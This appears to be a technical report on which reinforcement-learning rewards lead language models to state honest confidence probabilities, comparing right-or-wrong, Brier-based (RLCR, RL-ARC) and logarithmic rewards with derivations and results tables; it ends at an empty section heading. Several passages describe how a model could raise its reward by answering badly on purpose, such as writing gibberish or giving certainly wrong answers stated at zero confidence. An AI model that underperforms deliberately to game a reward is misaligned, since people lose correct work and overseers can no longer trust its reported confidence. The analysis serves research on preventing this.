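# Which reinforcement rewards make a language model report honest probabilities

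## What it takes for a reward to elicit an honest probability

A language model can write, next to an answer, a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the answer is right. Researchers call this number verbalized confidence because the model produces it as text. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that many systems route answers by their stated confidence, so a wrong answer with a high number gets through the filter. Without further training, the numbers can be very inaccurate. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave maths problems from the BigMath collection to Qwen 2.5, a small model with three billion parameters. It got a quarter of them right and wrote an average confidence of 0.95. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical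 reward for what it writes, can change these numbers, but whether it makes them honest depends on the reward.

Suppose for now that a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and that nothing distinguishes its good attempts from its bad ones, so the honest probability is 0.7. If the reward is *c* points for a right answer with stated confidence *c*, and minus *c* points for a wrong one, stating 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28 points on average. Stating 1 earns 0.4, so this reward teaches the model to state 1. If the reward is instead one point whenever the stated confidence is above one half for a right answer or below one half for a wrong one, 0.51 earns as much on average as 0.7 or 0.99. A third option is the Brier score, which penalizes the model by the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. All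 three rewards look sensible, but only the Brier score makes stating 0.7 better on average than stating any other number.

### How training acts on the number

The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs. During training, the model writes several complete outputs, called rollouts, for each question. Here, each rollout contains some reasoning, an answer and a confidence. The rollouts for one question form a group, and all the rollouts used in one update of the model form a batch. Tan and colleagues used 64 questions with 8 rollouts each, for a batch of 512. A program checks every answer and computes the rewards. A policy-gradient method then changes the model's weights to make rollouts with high reward more probable and rollouts with low reward less probable. The usual method in this literature, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout's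 reward with the average for its group. Standard GRPO applies the result of that comparison equally to every token in the rollout, so the digits of the confidence are strengthened or weakened along with the words of the answer.

Over many batches, the updates move the policy towards outputs with a high expected reward. Words such as "strategic" and "incentive" refer only to this process here. A policy that reports a probability of 1 for everything does so because rollouts containing a 1 earned more reward and the updates made them more common, not because it intends to bluff.

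### Proper and strictly proper rewards

Write *p* for the probability that the answer is right, *R*₁(*c*) for the reward when it is right and *R*₀(*c*) for the reward when it is wrong. The expected reward of reporting *c* is

*E*(*c*, *p*) = *p* · *R*₁(*c*) + (1 − *p*) · *R*₀(*c*).

A scoring rule, meaning any function that turns a report and an outcome into a score, is proper if for every *p* no report has a higher expected score than *c* = *p*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score (*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, 2026). The difference matters for training because a rule that is merely proper may give false reports the same expected score as the honest one. The one-half reward above is proper but not strictly proper, and the reward of plus or minus *c* is not proper.

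The idea comes from weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950, and John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. Much of the statistical literature treats scores as penalties, so lower is better. In this report, higher is better, as in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (Byrne, 2015).

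A reward that is highest for honest probabilities may still fail to train a model to report them. One minor obstacle is that models usually write confidence in fixed steps. Tan and colleagues allowed whole numbers from 0 to 100, and they prove that under mild assumptions the best report is then one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability. Fan and colleagues raise a more serious problem. In their experiments, the stated numbers clustered on a handful of values even before training. None of the three training methods they examined spread the numbers out, although two of them rewarded calibration. They think the clustering comes from sampling the number as text and that no change to the reward can fix it, so they calculate confidence from the model's token probabilities instead. If they are right, even a perfect reward will produce somewhat coarse written probabilities.

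### Which probability counts as honest

When the model writes its confidence, its answer is already either right or wrong, so in one sense the probability that it is right is 1 or 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain about a settled fact. An honest report therefore matches the probability supported by the model's information, which is the question plus everything the model has written so far. By a theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel's review, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when, whatever the forecaster has observed, only the probability conditional on that observation gets the best expected score.

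*CALIBER* (2026) separates the chance that a model will solve a question, before any answer exists, from the chance that a particular answer is right. Suppose that attempts at the 70% question no longer all look alike. In ten of twenty attempts, the model checks its result and the check works out, and nine of those ten answers are right. The other ten attempts contain no check, and five of them are right. That is still 14 out of 20, but the honest probabilities are now 0.9 for the checked answers and 0.5 for the unchecked ones. Writing 0.7 every time is a misreport, even though it matches the overall success rate.

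A flat 0.7 would nevertheless pass a calibration test. Calibration means that among answers given confidence *c*, a share *c* is right. Discrimination means that right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures failures of calibration: group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. For discrimination the usual measure is the AUC, also written AUROC. It is the share of right-wrong pairs of answers in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. For the twenty attempts the two measures come apart like this:

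| Confidence written on the twenty answers | ECE (0 is best) | AUC (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on all of them | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 with a check, 0.5 without | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 with a check, 0.98 without | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 on every right answer, 0.98 on every wrong one | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The flat 0.7 is calibrated but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to trust. The bottom row sorts the answers perfectly, which would take more information than the model in the example has, but a reader who took its numbers at face value would expect almost no errors among the six wrong answers. A strictly proper score penalizes both poor sorting and poor calibration. The average squared gap is 0.17 for the honest reports in the second row and 0.21 for the flat 0.7.

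In real training runs, a model can lower its calibration error largely by learning how often it succeeds overall, so a low ECE on its own is weak evidence of honesty in the sense used here. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent, a model acting step by step in a text game, with four different calibration rewards. Only 5.7% of its steps succeeded. Mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and calibration error fell with it. The paper attributes much of that gain to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, which it could express by reporting the same probability at every step. AUC improved less, rising by between 0.05 and 0.10 depending on the reward, which is evidence that the agent also learned which steps would succeed.

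### Three tests for a reward

The sections that follow put the same questions to every reward:

1. If nothing else in the batch changes, is the true probability the unique best report?
2. Does the answer change if the update credits each rollout with the total reward of the batch instead of its own reward?
3. Does the reward still favour the best answer?

If a reward depends only on a rollout's own number and outcome, question 1 is whether the reward is strictly proper. The proviso about the rest of the batch is needed because some rewards also depend on other rollouts. For example, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) ranks the rollouts for all the questions in a batch together by confidence, and the rank affects the reward. A confidence of 0.8 may then rank near the top of a batch of hard questions but near the bottom of a batch of easy ones.

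The policy writes each rollout without seeing the others in the batch, so it cannot adjust its report to them. Training therefore favours the report that does best on average over the batches it tends to produce. This is the true probability if that is the best report whatever the other rollouts contain. If the best report depends on the other rollouts, the report that training favours depends on what a typical batch contains, which shifts as the policy changes because the policy writes the whole batch.

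Question 2 distinguishes individual credit, where a rollout is reinforced by its own reward alone, from shared credit, where it is reinforced by the batch's total reward. The distinction doesn't matter if each reward depends only on its own rollout. Changing one report then changes only one term of the total, so the same report is best under either kind of credit. Byrne proves the corresponding result for sums of strictly proper scores. The distinction does matter when one report affects another rollout's reward. Suppose one point goes to whichever of two rollouts has the smaller error. Individual credit reinforces the rollout that wins the point, but shared credit reinforces nothing because the total is always one point. GRPO normally uses individual credit, but researchers sometimes derive a reward from a quantity measured over a whole batch, and an argument about that quantity may not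 hold for the individual rewards.

Question 3 arises because the model chooses the answer as well as the number, so it can always make *p* smaller by answering badly. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a model could be right with probability 0.7, but an honest report of 0.35 earns more reward on average than an honest report of 0.7. A policy that writes gibberish half the time and always reports 0.35 is then perfectly calibrated, and it earns more than a policy that always tries and reports 0.7. To rule this out, the expected reward of an honest report has to rise with the probability of being right. Tan and colleagues call this condition "best effort" and treat it as separate from propriety because a reward can satisfy either one without the other.

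### The right-or-wrong reward

The standard reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula then gives *E*(*c*, *p*) = *p*, which does not depend on the stated confidence. All reports between 0 and 1, including the true probability, therefore tie for best, so Tan and colleagues class this reward as weakly proper. Shared credit does not change this, and the reward does favour the best answer, as intended. Damani and colleagues add that it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer and treats an abstention like an error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that benchmarks that count only accuracy reward unwarranted guessing.

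The indifference holds only when the model writes its confidence down as a number. If the confidence is instead the model's probability of choosing an option, the same reward pushes it to an extreme. With two options whose chances of being right are 0.7 and 0.3, choosing the better one with probability *q* earns 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) on average, which is largest at *q* = 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a right-or-wrong reward will produce overconfidence in this setting.

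Written confidence also ends up high, though the reward does not favor high confidence. Tan and colleagues trained their Qwen model on BigMath with the right-or-wrong reward while it wrote a confidence beside each answer. Accuracy reached 67%, average confidence was 0.99, and the AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance. The model wrote 0.99 on average both on the easiest third of the problems, where it was right 95% of the time, and on the hardest third, where it was right 32% of the time. They had told the model in the prompt that higher confidence would score more on right answers and less on wrong ones, but the reward did not depend on confidence. Damani and colleagues found a similar result with a larger Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. Accuracy was 63%, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50, the same ECE and AUC that writing 1 every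 time would give.

A right-or-wrong reward does not directly favour high confidence. The reward is the same whatever number the model states, and because the number comes after the answer, the pushes towards different numbers cancel out on average for any given answer. Training could still raise the confidence by chance, or as a side effect of changing the rest of the output, since the same weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the number. The HotpotQA result fits the side-effect explanation, because Damani and colleagues left the confidence out of the right-or-wrong training and requested it only at evaluation. Some of the overconfidence was also there before reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues' model already wrote about 0.95 at that point, so the reward mostly failed to correct it. A larger rise appears in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), where right-or-wrong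 training with GRPO took a model's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

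## The Brier reward with a bonus for correct answers

The right-or-wrong reward ignores the written confidence. Damani and colleagues make the confidence count by subtracting its squared gap from the outcome. They call the method RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. Write *y* = 1 for a right answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one. A rollout with stated confidence *c* then earns

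*R* = *y* − (*c* − *y*)².

A right answer with a confidence of 1 earns one point, and a wrong answer with the same confidence loses one. At a confidence of 0, right and wrong answers both earn nothing.

### What a misreport costs

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)², which is 2*c* − *c*², and a wrong one earns −*c*². If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

*E*(*c*, *p*) = *p*(2*c* − *c*²) − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 2*pc* − *c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

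Only the second term of the last expression depends on the report, and it is zero only at *c* = *p*. The true probability is therefore the unique best report, so the reward is strictly proper. A misreport costs exactly its squared distance from *p*, and an honest report earns *p*². For the question that the model gets right 70% of the time, the numbers are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Cost of the misreport |
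|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Small misreports barely lower the average reward. When the honest probability is 0.7, stating 0.75 lowers it by 0.0025, while the reward for a single honest rollout differs by 1.4 points depending on whether the answer is correct. Training therefore gets a clear signal against gross overconfidence but a very faint one for fine adjustments.

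Each reward depends only on its own rollout, so crediting every rollout with the batch total would leave the best report unchanged. The reward also favours the best answer, because an honest report of *p* earns *p*² on average. An honest 0.7 earns 0.49, and an honest 0.5 earns 0.25. Damani and colleagues prove both that the reward favours calibrated reports and that it favours the best answer. The incentive to improve accuracy is weakest on very hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 points, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19. The right-or-wrong reward would add 0.1 in both cases. The incentive is never negative, but it would be on very hard questions if the Brier term had a larger weight.

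*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over people with different tolerances for risk. For example, suppose each reader acts on an answer only if its stated confidence *c* exceeds the reader's own threshold *t*. Acting on a right answer (*y* = 1) gains the reader 2(1 − *t*) points, acting on a wrong one (*y* = 0) loses 2*t*, and not acting earns zero. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average payoff is 2*cy* − *c*², which is the RLCR reward. Stating 0.9 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right lowers the expected payoff by 0.04. The whole loss comes from readers with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, who act when they would do better on average not to.

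### When the model samples its confidence

The derivation treats *c* as a number that the model simply picks. In fact the model samples it as text, and so has some probability π*ᵢ* of writing each allowed value *cᵢ*. Once the reasoning and the answer are on the page, the expected reward is

*p*² − Σ π*ᵢ* (*cᵢ* − *p*)².

This is linear in the probabilities π*ᵢ*. Moving probability from a worse value to a better one always raises the reward, so with the Brier score the best policy always writes the allowed value nearest to *p* (two values tie if *p* lies exactly halfway between them). Mixing values doesn't help, because the penalty applies to each written number separately. For example, when *p* is 0.7, a policy that writes 1 in 70% of rollouts and 0 in the other 30% has the right average confidence but earns 0.28, while one that always writes 0.7 earns 0.49. For rewards in general, Tan and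 colleagues could only narrow the best report down to the two allowed values around *p*.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for a supervised loss. The model writes an answer, and the method then reads the probability it gives to each confidence token, on a scale of either 0 to 100 or 0 to 9. The loss is the sum of the tokens' squared errors, each weighted by that token's probability, so the method doesn't need to sample a confidence. The proof follows the two steps above. The expected loss is linear in the token probabilities, so it is lowest when one token has all the probability, and that token is the one closest to the true probability that the answer is correct. On the scale from 0 to 9, the best token for the 70% question is 6, which stands for 6/9 or 0.67. The coarse scale therefore lowers the expected reward on this question by only about 0.001 points.

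Reinforcement learning on sampled confidences has the same optimum. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that RLCR's correctness bonus adds nothing, on average, to the update on the confidence token, because the answer is already fixed when the model writes its confidence. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, multiplies the expected update by (*G* − 1)/*G* for a group of *G* rollouts and does not change its direction.

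Training may not reach the optimum. In a standard policy gradient, the push towards a confidence value is the probability of writing it times the amount by which its expected reward exceeds the average. Suppose the model writes 0.95 on nearly every attempt at the 70% question and 0.7 once in a thousand. Writing 0.7 earns about 0.06 points more, but the push towards it is only a thousandth of that. The same paper found that the model's choice of confidence token varied little throughout its runs, and it argues that the policy therefore stays on a few values for as long as training lasts. The optimal policy also writes only one value for a given piece of reasoning, so the reward does favour settling on a single number, but the model may settle before it has tried the right one.

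A related reward works when the confidence is the model's probability of choosing an option. The right-or-wrong reward drives this probability to an extreme, but subtracting the probability of the chosen option from the reward prevents that. Suppose two options are correct with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the model chooses the better one 90% of the time. The better option earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and the worse one 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training lowers the 90%. At 70%, both earn zero on average, and training no longer pushes the probability up or down. *Narrow Decision Models* shows that the expected update is half the gradient of the Brier score, and recommends training on the score directly when the right option is known, because sampling only adds noise. The noise did no visible harm in *SanSi* (2026), which trained a model of this type both ways with three random seeds. Its ECE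 was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 with reinforcement learning, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 with the supervised loss, at similar accuracy.

### RLCR in training

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. One training set was a modified HotpotQA with 20,000 questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer the question in a third of cases and both in another third, so the model could answer some questions only from memory or by guessing. The other set had 15,000 Big-Math problems that had numerical answers and that another model, LLaMA-8B, solved at most 70% of the time.

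The researchers used GRPO with several changes. They did not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. Dividing would have shrunk the updates for groups with very large differences in reward, and they suggest that skipping this step might help with extreme miscalibration. They sampled 32 rollouts per question, used batches of 2,048, averaged the loss over all tokens in the local batch, and imposed no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They also rewarded outputs in the right format, with the same weight as the calibration reward.

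The comparison models included the untrained base model and a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The researchers also trained two separate classifiers to predict whether the right-or-wrong model's answers were correct. This approach requires running two large models. The table includes only the classifier that did better on the HotpotQA test. The "Other tasks" figures are averages over six question sets for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models.

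| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | AUC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
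| Big-Math | Base model | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Big-Math | Right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Big-Math | Right-or-wrong with classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Big-Math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy, as the derivation predicts. On maths, however, the classifier was just as well calibrated and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The ECE of 0.03 was measured on HotpotQA questions with both key paragraphs present, and these questions are easier than the training mix. On held-out questions built like the training set, RLCR had an ECE of 0.08, but its AUC was higher at 0.80, presumably because a missing paragraph is an obvious reason for doubt.

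RLCR changes the prompt as well as the reward, so that the model analyses its own uncertainty, but the prompt explains only a little of the improvement. Giving the analysis prompt to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards lowered its HotpotQA ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

### How finely a model can tell its answers apart

A strictly proper reward determines the best report given the information a model has, but not how much information it has. In the earlier example of twenty attempts, a model that cannot tell checked answers from unchecked ones does best to write 0.7 every time and receives an average reward of 0.49 per attempt. A model that can tell them apart writes 0.9 and 0.5 and receives the average of 0.81 and 0.25, which is 0.53. Both models are honest about what they can distinguish, and the second receives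 only 0.04 points more per attempt. Changing from a constant 1 to a constant 0.7 raises the reward by 0.09 points.

This suggests a simple check on trained models. A model with accuracy *a* that writes *a* beside every answer has an average squared gap of *a*(1 − *a*) and an ECE of zero. If a trained model's squared gap isn't clearly lower, its confidences are no better overall than that constant. The next table applies the check to several runs with the Brier reward. Three are further experiments by Damani and colleagues. One started from the right-or-wrong model and trained only the analysis and confidence, and two applied RLCR to other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. The last two rows are from *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which used RLCR with Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) and short programming tasks (MBPP).

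| Run | Accuracy | ECE | Average squared gap | Squared gap of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 44.4% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA, confidence trained alone | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.8% | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
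| Qwen3-8B, medical diagnosis | 55% | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 27% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The medical run has the lowest ECE in the table but is barely better than always reporting the same probability. In the programming run, the model did not learn to do even that. It was right about a quarter of the time, and its ECE was 0.53, compared with 0.56 under the right-or-wrong reward. The reward's optimum does not explain this, because both runs used the same reward and reporting 0.27 every time would have earned far more. It is less certain that Qwen3-8B failed on HotpotQA, since a model trained on questions with missing paragraphs may understate its chances of being right when both paragraphs are present.

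Qwen2.5-7B does better than the constant on HotpotQA, and its confidences cover the whole range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8. The right-or-wrong model put almost all of its confidences between 0.9 and 1. When only the confidence was trained, the AUC was just 0.53. Damani and colleagues suggest that the right-or-wrong model may vary its outputs too little to be a good starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to state a confidence may help each other. The first explanation would fit the problem of values that the model hardly ever samples.

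*ConfTuner* had similarly mixed results, even though its loss involves no sampling. When Li and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. The coarse scale doesn't explain the difference, because Ministral and Qwen used the same ten digits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model's architecture and how the optimization proceeds. Rare values also remain a problem without sampling noise, because the gradient of the loss for each token is still proportional to the token's current probability.

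What a model writes before its confidence affects the information it can use to set that confidence. When Li and colleagues asked their tuned Llama model for its confidence before the answer instead of after it, average AUC over five question sets fell from 0.67 to 0.64 and average ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.18. In their maths experiments, Damani and colleagues found that the model's analyses were generic and seldom mentioned particular steps of the solution, so they fine-tuned the base model on 500 analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, before applying RLCR. The examples contained no confidence scores, yet AUC on maths rose from 0.67 to 0.78, equal to the classifier's. The reward was unchanged, so the higher AUC must have come from this warm-up. On other tasks, the warm-up reduced accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8% because the model sometimes put arbitrary numbers in the answer field. Adding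 a line to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

Puri and colleagues trained a model to give three different answers with a confidence for each, applying the Brier penalty to all three. On the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so honest confidences would usually have added up to much less than 1. After training, the model's confidences still added up to about 1. Its ECE for the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the version that gave a single answer. Puri and colleagues say that exploration could in principle have corrected this but did not.

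The theorem guarantees nothing outside the training distribution, because its expectation is over the training questions. RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on other tasks includes both overconfidence and underconfidence. On SimpleQA, which contains obscure factual questions, the HotpotQA-trained model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. With accuracies this extreme, most of the first error has to be overconfidence and most of the second underconfidence. The model's confidence changed too little between a very hard set and a very easy one. The right-or-wrong model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but only because it wrote confidences between 0.85 and 1 on every set and this one was easy.

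Damani and colleagues also checked the models' confidence without using an answer key. If only one answer to a question can be right, honest confidences in different answers cannot add up to more than 1, so they sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. On HotpotQA, the totals for RLCR clustered around 1. On unfamiliar tasks they exceeded 1, but by less than the right-or-wrong model's totals did.

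### A second confidence for the reasoning

RLCR has become a baseline for later rewards. Some of these target only the ranking of confidences, and others target coverage, the share of questions a model can answer within a tolerated error rate. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which targets coverage, keeps the Brier term for consistency, although removing it made little difference or even helped.

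*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps the RLCR reward for the model's confidence in its answer, *c*, and has the model write a second number, *r*, for its confidence that the reasoning is sound. It subtracts 0.4(*c* − *r*)² from the reward if the answer is right, or 0.15*r*² if it is wrong. This penalty is meant to make the model report high confidence in an answer only when it also rates its reasoning highly.

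The new penalty shifts the optimum. It averages *a*(*c* − *r*)² + *br*², where *a* = 0.4*p* and *b* = 0.15(1 − *p*). For a given *c*, the best *r* is *ac*/(*a* + *b*), which reduces the penalty to *kc*², where *k* = *ab*/(*a* + *b*). The expected reward is then 2*pc* − (1 + *k*)*c*², which is highest at *c* = *p*/(1 + *k*). On the 70% question, the best confidence is about 0.67 for the answer and 0.58 for the reasoning. The reward is therefore no longer strictly proper for the answer confidence, but with these weights the best answer confidence is never more than 0.03 below *p*, and a more likely answer still has a higher expected reward.

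Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on Big-Math with both rewards. On unfamiliar tasks, average ECE was 0.16 with *RL-ARC* and 0.20 with RLCR, while AUC was 0.54 for both. Across six maths sets, average ECE was 0.18 with *RL-ARC* and 0.22 with RLCR. But *RL-ARC* had the higher ECE on held-out Big-Math problems, 0.06 against 0.03, and the two were nearly equal on the easy GSM8K set, at 0.25 and 0.24. The advantage of *RL-ARC* on maths therefore came from the other four sets. Three of those contain only 100 competition problems in total but make up half of the average.

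We would expect this pattern from a reward that lowers confidence, which helps where a model is overconfident and does harm elsewhere. An ablation supports this explanation. ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.15 with only the penalty on wrong answers, but 0.21 with only the penalty on right answers, which is no better than RLCR. Lee and Lee also randomly shuffled the trained model's confidences among its answers, which keeps the same set of numbers but removes any link to particular answers. On maths, shuffling raised ECE only from 0.18 to 0.19, so most of the improvement over RLCR's 0.22 came from the overall distribution of confidences. On the unfamiliar tasks, it raised ECE from 0.16 to 0.19, so most of the improvement there depended on which answer got which confidence.

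## The logarithmic reward

Under the Brier reward, a wrong answer loses at most one point, so a model that errs loses little more at a stated confidence of 1 than at 0.95. A logarithmic reward puts no limit on the loss. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a logarithmic reward. A right answer with stated confidence *c* earns log *c* and a wrong one earns log(1 − *c*), in natural logarithms. Every reward is zero or negative. At a confidence of 0.7, a right answer earns −0.36 and a wrong one −1.20. At 0.99 the two rewards are −0.01 and −4.61, and at 1 a wrong answer earns minus infinity.

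### Why the true probability is the best report

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

*E*(*c*, *p*) = *p* log *c* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *c*).

Its slope in *c* is *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*), which simplifies to (*p* − *c*)/(*c*(1 − *c*)). The slope is positive below *p* and negative above it, so the true probability is the unique best report and the reward is strictly proper. Subtracting *E*(*c*, *p*) from *E*(*p*, *p*) gives the cost of a misreport:

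*D*(*p*, *c*) = *p* log(*p*/*c*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the stated probabilities. It is zero only when the two agree, and it is asymmetric. Stating 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 gives a loss of 0.154, but stating 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 gives a loss of 0.116. The Brier loss is 0.04 in both cases. With two outcomes, the quadratic rule is the only one with a symmetric loss, a result that *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) credits to Savage.

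As with the Brier reward, the best report is the same under individual and shared credit, but the reward does not favour the best answer. An honest report has an expected reward of *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is the negative of the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An honest 0.7 and an honest 0.3 both earn −0.61. The highest possible reward is zero, which a model can earn by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) uses the same decomposition to discuss exams, where calibrated students can raise their expected score only by learning more. Students cannot change which option is correct, but a model that writes its own answers can raise its expected reward by making them wrong.

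### Logarithmic and Brier costs side by side

| True probability | Stated confidence | Logarithmic cost | Brier cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.040 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.040 | 3.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.778 | 0.084 | 9.2 |
| 0.7 | 1 | infinite | 0.090 | – |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.309 | 0.084 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.071 | 0.0081 | 8.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.014 | 0.00008 | 174 |
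| 0.99 | 1 | infinite | 0.0001 | – |

A misreport always loses at least twice as much expected reward under the logarithmic reward as under the Brier reward. Doubling the Brier reward would leave its best report unchanged, so how this ratio varies matters more than its minimum. For small misreports the ratio is about 1/(2*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the true probability, which gives 2.4 at 0.7 and 51 at 0.99. The ratio is higher when the true or the stated probability is close to 0 or 1. This applies to underconfidence too. Under the logarithmic reward, stating 0.9 for an answer that is 99% likely to be right loses almost as much expected reward as stating 0.5 for one that is 70% likely.

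*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows why the choice of score matters for rare events. If an earthquake has a probability of 0.001, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.002, but its expected logarithmic score is minus infinity. The same is true of rare errors: when an answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, a stated confidence of 1 earns a higher expected Brier reward than any confidence below 0.98. A user who needs to distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 0.01% chance therefore has reason to prefer the logarithmic reward, though the Brier reward may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to double-check an answer.

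### How rare errors come to dominate

Suppose 100 answers are each 99% likely to be right, and exactly one is wrong. With the logarithmic reward, reporting 0.999 instead of the honest 0.99 gains a total of 0.90 points on the 99 right answers and loses 2.30 on the wrong one. With the Brier reward, the gain is 0.0098 and the loss is 0.0179. In both cases, the loss on the one wrong answer exceeds the total gain on the right ones. Any smooth strictly proper reward has this feature. For the honest report to be best when *p* = *c*, the reward for a wrong answer must fall *c*/(1 − *c*) times as fast as the reward for a right answer rises at a stated confidence of *c*, which is 999 times as fast at 0.999.

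Confident errors have a larger effect, relative to the rest of the batch, under the logarithmic reward than under the Brier reward. The slope of the Brier reward never exceeds 2, whereas the slope of the logarithmic reward for a wrong answer at confidence *c* is 1/(1 − *c*), which is 1,000 at 0.999. When the model samples its confidence as text, the reward scales the update. A wrong answer earns −6.9 at 0.999 and −1.2 at 0.7, so a few confident errors can account for much of an update. The correction for overconfidence is also irregular. If answers given at 0.999 are right 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 of them contain no error, and such a batch favours 0.999 over 0.99.

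An infinite penalty would make the average reward of a batch infinite and the update undefined. Bickel, whose students assigned probabilities to exam options, defended the infinite penalty as a benefit. A student who gave the correct option a probability of zero had to drop the class or fail it, unless they had chosen a "safe harbor" that replaced zeros with a small number such as 0.001. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) takes the opposite view and speculates that very large losses could make learners too afraid to give high probabilities.

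### What clipping changes

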